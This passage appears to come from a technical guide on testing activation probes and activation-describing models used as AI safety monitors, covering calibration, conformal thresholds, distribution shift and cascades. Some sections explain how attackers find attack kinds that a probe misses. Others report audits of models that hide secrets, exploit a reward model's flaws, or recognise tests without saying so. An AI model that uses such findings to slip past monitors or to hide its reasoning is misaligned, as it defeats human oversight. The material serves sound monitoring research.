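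Larger test sets of the same five kinds would hardly narrow this interval, because sampling error adds a variance of at most about 0.15 to the log-odds of any one set, while the variance between sets is 2.2. Testing more kinds of attack would help somewhat, but 20 sets with the same spread would still give an interval of 0.5% to 73%. Narrowing it much further would require a probe whose miss rate varies less from one kind of attack to another.

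Even for this wide interval, the 95% is only nominal, because the calculation assumes that the sixth set comes from the same population as the other five. Kramár and colleagues chose their sets to represent particular difficulties rather than drawing them at random, and they designed the probe with one of these difficulties, long prompts, in mind. The training data also included short and multi-turn attacks. The sets overlap in content too, because the jailbreaks and the stories are both versions of the short attacks.

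Attackers also choose what to send. If miss rates for new kinds of attack are normally distributed on the log-odds scale, with the mean and standard deviation above, the typical miss rate for one new kind is about 10%. An attacker who tries ten new kinds and keeps the most successful would typically find one that the probe misses about half the time.

### Discrepancy

Engineers have a similar problem when the simulator itself is wrong about the physical world, because running it more often does not help. Kennedy and O’Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced a separate term for this, the discrepancy:

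observation = simulator output + discrepancy + observation error

The discrepancy is the gap between the simulator and the real system that remains even with the best parameters. If an emulator replaces the simulator, it adds its own uncertainty.

History matching, a method for ruling out parameter settings that could not have produced the observed data, shows how these uncertainties combine. Jackson and colleagues calculate an "implausibility" I for each setting:

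I² = (emulator's prediction − observation)² / (emulator variance + discrepancy variance + observation variance)

They discard settings where I exceeds a cutoff, usually 3. They then run the simulator again on settings that remain, build better emulators there, and repeat. The cutoff comes from a theorem that at least 95% of any continuous distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean, however skewed it is. In their model of plant root growth, the first 22 observations ruled out all but 0.00006% of the space of possible settings.

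Leaving out the discrepancy can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the emulator predicts 2.0 and the observation is 2.9, with standard deviations of 0.2 for the emulator, 0.3 for the discrepancy and 0.1 for the observation. The variances add to 0.14, so I is 0.9/√0.14 = 2.4 and the engineer keeps the setting. Without the discrepancy, I would be 4.0 and the engineer would discard a setting that may well be right.

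For a probe, you can add the variances in the same way on the log-odds scale if the errors are independent. The discrepancy then covers sources of error that the spread between test sets does not, such as mislabelled test data or attackers who adapt to the monitor. But Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found in 2014 that data alone may not be enough to estimate the size of the discrepancy.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) uses the example of a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator computes work as βx. The true value of β is 0.65, but friction reduces the actual work to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). If an engineer ignores this discrepancy and fits β to observations with x between 0.1 and 4, more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Using the fitted line to predict the work at x = 6, where the true value is 3.00, gives the following results.

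| Observations | Estimate of β | Predicted work at x = 6 | Standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 3.37 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 3.43 | 0.07 | 6 |

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then added a discrepancy term, modelled as a zero-mean Gaussian process. Predictions within the range of the data became accurate and improved with more observations, but beyond that range more observations did not help. For any value of β, some discrepancy makes the model fit the data perfectly, so we can't tell from the data how much of the output is due to β and how much to the discrepancy. The fit also gives no information about the discrepancy at larger x. Better predictions at larger x need prior knowledge, for example that friction always reduces the work and reduces it more as the effort grows.

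A team that has labelled cases from its own traffic can measure how far the error in use differs from the error on the test set, and correct for it. Predicting the error on a new kind of attack is harder because it means extrapolating beyond the data, so the team has to state what it believes and why. It is often clear that the miss rate will rise, because attackers tend to learn from failed attempts. If the team judges that this could add up to 2 to the log-odds of a miss, a measured miss rate of 8.6% becomes a range of 8.6% to 41%. The documentation of mogp-emulator also relies on expert judgement when there are too few observations to estimate the discrepancy. An approver should see the judged part separately from the measured part, since people may reasonably disagree about the judgement.

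### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can set a threshold or an interval with a guaranteed error rate without assuming any particular distribution of scores. To limit false alarms, a team can use it as follows:

1. Freeze the probe, including the way it combines tokens.
2. Collect n harmless cases that played no part in training it, and record their scores.
3. For each new case, count how many of these scores are at least as high as the new one, and call this number k.
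4. Calculate p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).
5. Raise an alarm if p is no greater than the target rate α.

With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the probe raises an alarm if at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. A harmless new case is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. p is a rank, not the probability that the case is harmless.

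The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. Independent cases from a single unchanging source meet this condition, but traffic that drifts over time and biased calibration sets do not. For example, if a team collected only harmless cases that its monitor had already cleared, the highest harmless scores would be missing and the threshold would be too low.

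The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 999 cases, the actual false positive rate for a particular set will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. By Gao's rule, a team that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the limit has to set it higher, at the fifth-highest calibration score.

For a forecast of a number, the team calculates the absolute error on each of n calibration cases and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 10%, this is the 90th smallest. If that error is 0.3, each new interval is the forecast plus or minus 0.3, and on average at least 90% of these intervals will contain the label. But the intervals are equally wide for easy and hard prompts, so they may cover nearly all the easy cases and far fewer of the hard ones. If the label is the share of refusals in ten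 samples, the coverage also applies to that noisy share rather than to the true probability of refusal.

### Results with probes

Bista and colleagues compared conformal thresholds with thresholds set in the usual way on validation data, for a target false positive rate of 1%. One scorer, the older model Claude Sonnet 4, gave only 11 different scores. Its false positive rate reached 4.0% with the usual threshold but was 0.8% with the conformal one. For a small trained classifier with over a thousand different scores, the rates were 0.8% and 0.6%. Probes also give finely graded scores, so conformal thresholds will probably improve their error rates only modestly.

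A valid threshold can still be useless because the guarantee doesn't cover misses. With scores from GPT-4o, the conformal threshold kept false positives at 0.1% but caught only 56.4% of the unwanted emails, compared with 88.7% at the usual threshold. Bista and colleagues would reject that scorer for this purpose.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, were among the first to combine these ideas with probes. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of a prompt to predict what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse a request. A probe makes a prediction only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise the model runs as usual. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, the probe made a prediction about refusal in 83% of cases, and over 90% of those predictions were right. On 27 text classification datasets,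 using confident predictions in place of the model's written reasoning cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

However, their guarantee is weaker than it appears. They chose the lowest threshold at which 90% of the confident predictions on validation data were right, with no allowance for sampling error. Standard conformal coverage also applies to all cases taken together, so it does not guarantee 90% accuracy among the cases a probe answers. When the probes predicted whether the model would follow a required data format, their accuracy fell as low as 84%.

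A more recent paper, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), applies conformal prediction to probes that warn when a robot is about to fail. It calibrates on the highest score from each successful run, so the limit on false alarms applies to a whole run, however many times the probe scores it. The paper also describes a procedure that tests each candidate threshold against limits on both false alarms and late detections, and returns no threshold if none passes. This procedure addresses the gap in the basic method, but it needs labelled failures as well as successes.

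*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses a linear probe to decide when a model can stop reasoning early. The measured risk stayed below the target on both tasks, at 2.2% and 3.3%, although the probe was poor at identifying when stopping was safe. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) finds a single calibrated threshold simple and effective for monitoring text as a model writes it, but likewise cautions that the monitor's performance depends on the quality of the score it uses.

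### When the inputs change in a known way

Suppose a team calibrates a probe on 900 English and 100 Welsh conversations. At the chosen threshold, the probe flags 0.5% of the harmless English conversations and 5.5% of the harmless Welsh ones, so the overall false positive rate is 1.0%. If the probe then monitors a service where half the conversations are Welsh, the rate rises to 3.0%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by weighting the calibration cases. Each case gets the weight

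w = (how common such inputs are in deployment) / (how common they are in calibration)

Here the weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for English and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for Welsh. The calculation of p then adds up weights instead of counting cases:

p = (weight of the new case + total weight of calibration cases scoring at least as high) / (weight of the new case + total weight of all calibration cases)

The weighted version restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on noise measurements from aircraft wings, with a 90% coverage target. After they changed the mix of inputs, ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the true values and weighted ones covered 90.8%.

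Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is (Σw)²/Σw², which is 360 for the 1,000 conversations in the example. *KMM-CP* (2026) also notes that calibration data must include every kind of input that occurs in deployment. If the calibration set contained no Welsh conversations, weighting could not account for them.

The weights are usually unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs, and coverage was still 91.0%. But each of their inputs had only five numbers. With 4,096 numbers per activation and a few thousand examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets perfectly, which would make the weights zero or infinite. A team is better off estimating the weights from a few named factors, such as language and length. Tibshirani and colleagues show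 that this is valid if the mix of those factors has changed but the inputs within each category have not.

### Which guarantees survive an unknown shift

No useful guarantee holds under an arbitrary unknown shift, but some hold if the shift is limited. Bista and colleagues give a bound based on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the target false positive rate is α and the distance between harmless cases in calibration and in use is ε, the false positive rate in use is at most α + ε. For example, with a target of 1% and a distance of 2%, it is at most 3%.

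Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a similar limit on how much coverage prediction intervals can lose. They show that the limit can be based on the distance between the distributions of the errors, which may be much smaller than the distance between the distributions of the whole inputs. They also recommend giving recent calibration cases more weight when traffic drifts gradually. These weights are fixed in advance, so the team does not need to know what the shift is, and the method keeps its full guarantee if there is no shift. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the limit by using the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller than the total variation distance. None of these results provides an estimate of how large the shift will be.

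Real shifts in the data can raise error rates enough to matter. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a classifier on harmless email from one collection and tested it on harmless email from another, its false positive rate was 2.1%, against a target of 1%. Gao calibrated a probe to predict when an agent would carry out instructions planted by an attacker. The threshold should have kept false alarms below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but with the code, probe and threshold unchanged, the probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. Without a shift, this many false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

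What survives depends on which part of the traffic has changed.

| Change in deployment | Limit on false positive rate | Limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks become more or less frequent but are otherwise the same | Holds | Holds |
| New kinds of attack appear | Holds | Fails |
| The mix of familiar harmless inputs changes in a known way | Holds after weighting | Holds |
| Unfamiliar harmless inputs appear | Fails, unless the size of the shift has a known limit | Holds |

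The share of alarms that are real changes in every row, so the team has to recalculate it even where both limits hold.

An operator can detect a rise in the false positive rate without labels. If almost all requests are harmless, the false positive rate can be at most slightly higher than the share of requests that the probe flags. The operator can't check the miss rate this way, because a missed attack looks the same in the logs as a harmless request.

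## Test surrogate networks that answer in words

Auditors can estimate a surrogate's error rate only if it scores a behaviour that someone has already defined. But they often suspect that something is wrong with a model without knowing what, so they can't train a probe for it. Researchers have therefore built surrogates that take in activations and describe them in English. These descriptions are much easier to read than a score but much harder to test.

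### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. An auditor uses it as follows:

1. Run the target model on a prompt and record its activations at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt for the oracle, with the number of that layer, one placeholder per activation, and a question such as "What is the secret word?"
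3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length: h + |h| × v/|v|.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The scaling keeps the direction of v but discards its length, so an oracle can't use anything the length might indicate.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a target model's instructions, such as the tone they specified. Others were yes-or-no questions about texts from seven classification datasets. In the rest, over half of the total, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones.

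They then tested the oracles on model organisms fine-tuned to have hidden traits. The training had used activations only from the original models. In the Taboo test, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word that it never writes. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, the target follows a hidden instruction written in code. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method, but prompting the target to reveal its secret worked better still. On models fine-tuned to give bad advice, for example about money, the oracle did as well as an existing method that needs tuning for each task.

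The secrets did not appear in the text, so these results are good evidence that oracles can extract information from activations. But with an accuracy of 21%, about four in five answers were wrong, and nothing in an answer showed whether it was correct.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a design from Anthropic that needs no question. A language model called the verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of under 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation from it. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small squared error, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller. The usual measure of success is

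share of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

Both models start as copies of the target. They first train on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the share to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five kinds of information that the researchers already knew from the context. The descriptions became more informative during training, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five, so these tests can't show that the autoencoder is needed. In a more convincing test, AI agents audited a model organism that secretly exploits known flaws in the system that scores its answers. Agents with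 an autoencoder could find this root cause without seeing the organism's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

Anthropic also used autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt gave any plausible reason for it, such as the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the auditors changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate method that traces causes inside the model supported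 this.

The auditors also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They took descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The flagged share generally fell when they made prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards believing it was in a test. However, with 50 descriptions per transcript, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of transcripts if the errors were independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the flagged share only to compare conditions, not as an estimate of how often the model believes it is in a test.

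### Why the usual measures do not fit

An answer in words comes without a probability, so there is no threshold to set or calibration to check. Asking the oracle for its confidence doesn't help. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles for their confidence on the Taboo test, and one wrote "100" almost every time.

An answer can also be too vague to be wrong. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the published oracles on tasks relevant to safety. They took 77 readings from 33 pieces of reasoning about mathematics, physics and logic, and 49.4% of the responses were generic. A typical one was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits most mathematics problems. Marking such answers as correct would make the oracle look far better than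 it is.

Finally, a correct answer may not come from the activations. Oracles learn to reconstruct nearby text, so an oracle that mentions modular arithmetic may only have recovered those words from the previous sentence. An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles whether Chinese models were hiding information about three politically sensitive topics. The oracles detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and in seven of nine without them. Anthropic describes a subtler problem, in which a target model represents several clues that a user is Irish but has not combined them to infer the user's nationality. If the oracle makes that inference itself, it is right about the user but wrongly attributes the conclusion to the target model.

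### Where oracles have failed and where they have worked

Jakkli and colleagues designed several tasks that an oracle can't solve by recovering nearby text. When they asked the oracle which number the target was about to give for an arithmetic problem, it kept answering 10 or 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. In another task, they gave the target either a complete problem or one with a fact missing, then recorded activations over identical neutral words. The oracle answered that information was missing in 59% of the complete cases and 57% of the incomplete ones, and it classified both cases the same way in 53 of 54 pairs.

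Jakkli and colleagues also tried to distinguish reasoning influenced by the user's opinion from other reasoning. The oracle had an AUROC of 0.60 at best, compared with 0.77 for a probe scored on its own training data. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) dispute this kind of result. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No", but the difference between the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. That may not fully explain the earlier result, which was already an AUROC, unless Jakkli and colleagues calculated it from the written answers. Both studies took their prompts from the same dataset, Scruples, but Jakkli and colleagues used only 20 of them, so their figure is imprecise.

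The trial had positive results too. When the target model changed course in its reasoning, the oracle picked the right reason from four options 66% of the time, against 47% for a language model that saw only the same few words. But there were only 15 questions, so the oracle got just three more right. It succeeded more clearly with a model that had been nudged very slightly towards talking like a pirate. The oracle mentioned the sea and adventure while the model's text still looked normal to another language model.

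This may help explain why oracles do so well on model organisms, since fine-tuning can have an effect similar to a constant nudge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested both designs on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the experimenters renamed the function's parameters. An AI agent predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour no better with access to an oracle or an autoencoder than from the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

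The evidence that both designs work therefore comes mainly from tests on planted traits and from audits where people checked the readings by other means. A probe is usually the better choice for a behaviour that a team can define and label. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles to match linear probes on particular tasks, but none beat the probes significantly.

### A test procedure

The team should first write questions whose answers it knows, and record those answers before looking at any output. A generic answer counts as wrong. The questions should resemble the intended use, as they do in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). In one of its tests, a model can't finish a clerical task because a tool is broken, and it invents the result. Bazzani and Mossing then check whether the autoencoder's description of that passage indicates that the model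 knows it is making things up.

If the team can list the possible answers, it should have the oracle score each one rather than write a free answer. Torrielli and colleagues did this with the 20 Taboo words, rescaling the scores to add up to 1. They also sampled 20 free answers and used the share that agreed as the confidence. The AUROCs in the table show how well each confidence measure separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

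| Oracle for | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, listed answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement of 20 samples | AUROC, listed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Giving the oracle a list of possible answers produces a probability for each, so the earlier checks of calibration and error rates apply. But the oracle then always picks an answer from the list, even for a model with no secret, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such list to give it.

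Next, the team should repeat every question with activations from unrelated inputs, and again with no activations. If the answers stay the same, they don't depend on the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often an autoencoder names a secret word that belongs to a different model. The rate was mostly below 2%, but reached 12.6% for "snow". If one model in 20 hid the word "snow", and the autoencoder named it for half of those models and for 12.6% of the others, only about 17% of its "snow" readings would be right.

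Unrelated inputs are an easy control because a surrogate can pass just by recognising the topic. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead use closely matched inputs, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the loan of a book fits both sentences equally well, so it gets no credit.

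As with probes, the results should also be compared with those of a model that sees only the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that for some tasks the activations add nothing to what the text provides. For a fair comparison, the text-only model needs enough context. When Jakkli and colleagues asked a language model why the target was about to change course, it got 0 of 181 cases right from the few words at that point, but 51 when it also saw the user's prompt. The text-only model should also be the strongest available. Qwen3-8B usually judged a writer's age, period or native language more accurately from Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions than from the text, but Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either.

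Repeated sampling then helps to remove guesses. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for each Taboo word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% among the answers kept, but kept only 19.4% of the cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the auditor would see 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, and would lose most of the 466 that a single sample gets right. Samples can also agree because the oracle gives the same answer whatever the input, such as 10 for every arithmetic problem. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so even if no sample mentions a concept, that is not evidence that the concept is absent.

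Before anyone relies on an important reading, they should confirm it with evidence that doesn't come from the surrogate, as the auditors of Opus 4.6 did with changed prompts and training data. An intervention can also help. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the surrogate's description to mention a mouse, used the reconstructor to convert both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. This supports the reading that the model had planned its rhyme, although the evidence is not fully independent because the test uses the surrogate's own reconstructor.

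### What good reconstruction proves

If the reconstructor can recover an activation from a description, the description must contain enough information to identify that activation, but its claims may still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a word that leads the reconstructor to the right region earns the same reward even if it describes that region wrongly. In early training runs without the preparatory summaries, some descriptions became garbled while reconstruction still improved.

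Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B that describes an activation in words and then reconstructs the activation from the description. In all 320 comparisons, the right description gave a closer reconstruction than a description of another conversation. When compared with copies of itself that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the right description gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

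The experiment treats the autoencoder's own description as the true one, which is doubtful. Lek and colleagues checked descriptions from four released autoencoders against the source texts and found that 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, with the highest figure for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of Denamganaï's edits may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, which would pull the result towards 50%. An unsupported claim isn't always false, though, since a description may refer to something in the model's processing that the text doesn't mention.

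Even so, a language model given only the descriptions correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the source texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are right more often than specific details, and that claims are more likely to be right if they recur at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

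Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best single guess does not improve and the verbaliser gets no reward.

More training is therefore not a reliable remedy. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Bazzani and Mossing saw two of their test scores fall during long training while reconstruction kept improving. They reduced false claims by having a language model reward true ones during a short final phase of training,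 but doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

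## Decide which actions a prediction may trigger

An auditor can treat a surrogate's description as a lead to investigate, but a numerical score can trigger an action without anyone reading it. Whoever approves a surrogate should list the actions its score may trigger, because far more error is acceptable for some actions than for others.

| Action | Effect of a false alarm | What the team has to know first |
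|---|---|---|
| Log the case for later study | Wastes a little storage and an analyst's time | The score ranks cases usefully |
| Refer the case to a second check | Wastes computation or a reviewer's time | The miss rate, since the second check never sees the cases that the probe lets through |
| Block the request | Denies a legitimate user an answer | Both error rates on live traffic |
| Steer the model | Changes what the model writes | The error on the options that the probe itself selects |

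A probe that catches 60% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2% may be worth using for logging, or as one of several filters. But if one request in 10,000 is an attack, the probe would be a poor basis for blocking, because it would block more than 300 harmless requests for every attack it stopped.

### Derive the threshold from the costs

Suppose a request has a probability p of being an attack. Blocking it costs F if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. Letting it through costs M if it is an attack, so the expected cost is pM. Blocking is cheaper when

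p > F / (F + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of the threshold in which correct decisions can also do harm. If wrongly blocking a request does 10 units of harm and missing an attack does 1,000 (M), the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%, so the operator should block some requests that are almost certainly harmless. M should include only the harm that blocking would prevent. If half of the blocked attackers succeed anyway by rephrasing, M falls to 500 and the threshold rises to about 2%.

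The consequences of an error can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. By the same reasoning, a monitor could use a lower threshold for an agent that can change a company's servers than for one that can only read documents.

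The formula only works if p is correct for live traffic. Many probes train on data that is half positive, so their scores are far too high where attacks are rare. Elkan gives a correction for this, which is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of an attack in live traffic) / (odds of an attack in the training data)

If the training data were balanced and one in 10,000 live requests is an attack, a score of 0.9 corresponds to corrected odds of 9 × 1/9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. The original score must be about 0.99 to reach the 1% threshold. The correction assumes that only the proportion of attacks has changed, and that attacks and harmless requests each look the same as they did in the training data.

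Miscalibration can lead to bad decisions even when the ranking is good. Take the overconfident probe from the made-up calibration example, and suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the operator acts on scores above 0.10. The probe gives 500 of its 1,000 cases a score of 0.05, so the operator ignores them, but 95 of them are positive. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1, these misses add up to a loss of 855, while acting on all 500 cases would have led to a loss of 405. Over the whole set, the total loss is 1,043 instead of 593.

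Recalibration fixes this. For classifiers that rank well but give extreme probabilities, Elkan suggests finding the best threshold by experiment instead.

### The weights behind the Gemini thresholds

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. They gave each miss rate a weight of 5, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, and the false positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. The validation data contained only ordinary traffic and short attacks, so only the weights of 50 and 5 applied. With those weights, they would accept up to ten more percentage points of missed attacks to avoid one more point of false alarms.

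These weights seem to treat false alarms as the worse error, but they apply to rates rather than to individual cases. With a base rate π, the weight on the miss rate corresponds to πM and the weight on the false positive rate to (1 − π)F, so

M / F = (5/50) × (1 − π)/π

The weights imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm if one request in 10,000 is an attack, but only about 100 times as bad if one in 1,000 is. An operator who copies the weights without checking the base rate may adopt a very different judgement about how bad the two errors are relative to each other.

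Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, but changed the weight because miss rates were extremely high. The table compares the results for the design they selected.

| Test inputs | Measure | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests | False positive rate | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False positive rate | 2.01% | 6.71% |
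| Short attacks | Miss rate | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Miss rate | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Miss rate | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The choice of weights changed some error rates by a factor of three, as much as many improvements in probe design do. An approver should therefore see and agree to the weights before looking at the results.

### Refer uncertain cases to a larger model

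A cascade lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a larger model.

The costs determine both thresholds. In the earlier example, suppose a review by the larger model costs 0.1. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, referral is the cheapest option for any probability between 0.01% and 99%. If it misses 20% of attacks and flags 0.3% of harmless requests, the expected cost of referral is

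0.1 + 0.2 × 1,000p + 0.003 × 10(1 − p)

and the range shrinks to between 0.016% and 4.7%. Above 4.7%, the attacks that the reviewer would miss cost more than the harmless requests that the operator would block. This assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same at every probe score, although cases that are hard for the probe may be hard for the reviewer too.

To find the best pair of thresholds, Kramár and colleagues started by sending every request to Gemini. They then moved requests to the probe from both ends of its ranking, always choosing the step that added the least error per Gemini call avoided. Some steps reduced the error because the probe was right where Gemini was wrong. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.09% of the harmless security questions and missed 8.74% of known jailbreaks, while the probe wrongly flagged 6.71% and missed 2.41%. Flash did much better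 on rewritten attacks.

The probe alone had a weighted test error of 2.64%, Flash alone had 2.04%, and the best cascade had a lower error than either. That cascade referred 8% of requests to Flash according to the paper's main chart, but about 3% according to an appendix. Other cascade settings matched Flash's accuracy for about a fiftieth of its cost. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending.

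The evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weak, because the 95% intervals are wide and mostly overlap. The probe's interval covers only variation between random starting points, while Flash's covers only uncertainty from the limited size of the test set. Kramár and colleagues also chose the cascade's thresholds on the test data, which makes its lowest error look somewhat lower than it would be on new data. It is much more certain that the cascade saves computation.

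A cascade can't correct a confident mistake. If an unfamiliar attack scores near zero, it never reaches the larger model. An operator should therefore also send the larger model any input that fails the distance check, whatever its score, and a small random sample of the rest.

### When to use a language model instead

For many tasks, skipping the probe and having a language model classify every case is simpler. The model doesn't need a labelled training set, and a team can change what it detects by editing the prompt. In the Gemini tests, Flash and Pro both had a lower weighted error than the selected probe. Better prompts may not bring large improvements, though. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternative prompts, and none lowered both the false positive rate and the miss rate.

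The main argument for a probe is its low cost. Monitoring all traffic with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service, while the Gemini probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model classifiers. A cheaper language model is not always a good compromise, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a weighted error of 3.71%, higher than the probe's. In preliminary tests on harmful prompts, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that even a linear probe with 5,377 parameters outperformed GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini. Those are old, small models, so the result is weak evidence of how probes compare with the best current ones.

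Probes also have an advantage when the text may be misleading, as when a model lies about something the reader can't check. They can help too when a behaviour is easier to show with examples than to describe in a prompt.

A team can check whether a probe is worth adding by comparing three monitors, as Gao does in each setting: one that uses only the visible text, one that uses only activations, and one that uses both. Gao deliberately makes the text monitor strong. For agents that may meet planted instructions, the text monitor combines word counts and details of the agent's tools with three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, twice the size of the model that supplies the activations. If the combined monitor is no better than the text monitor, the probe adds no information, though it can still save money.

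### Choosing the highest score favours overrated options

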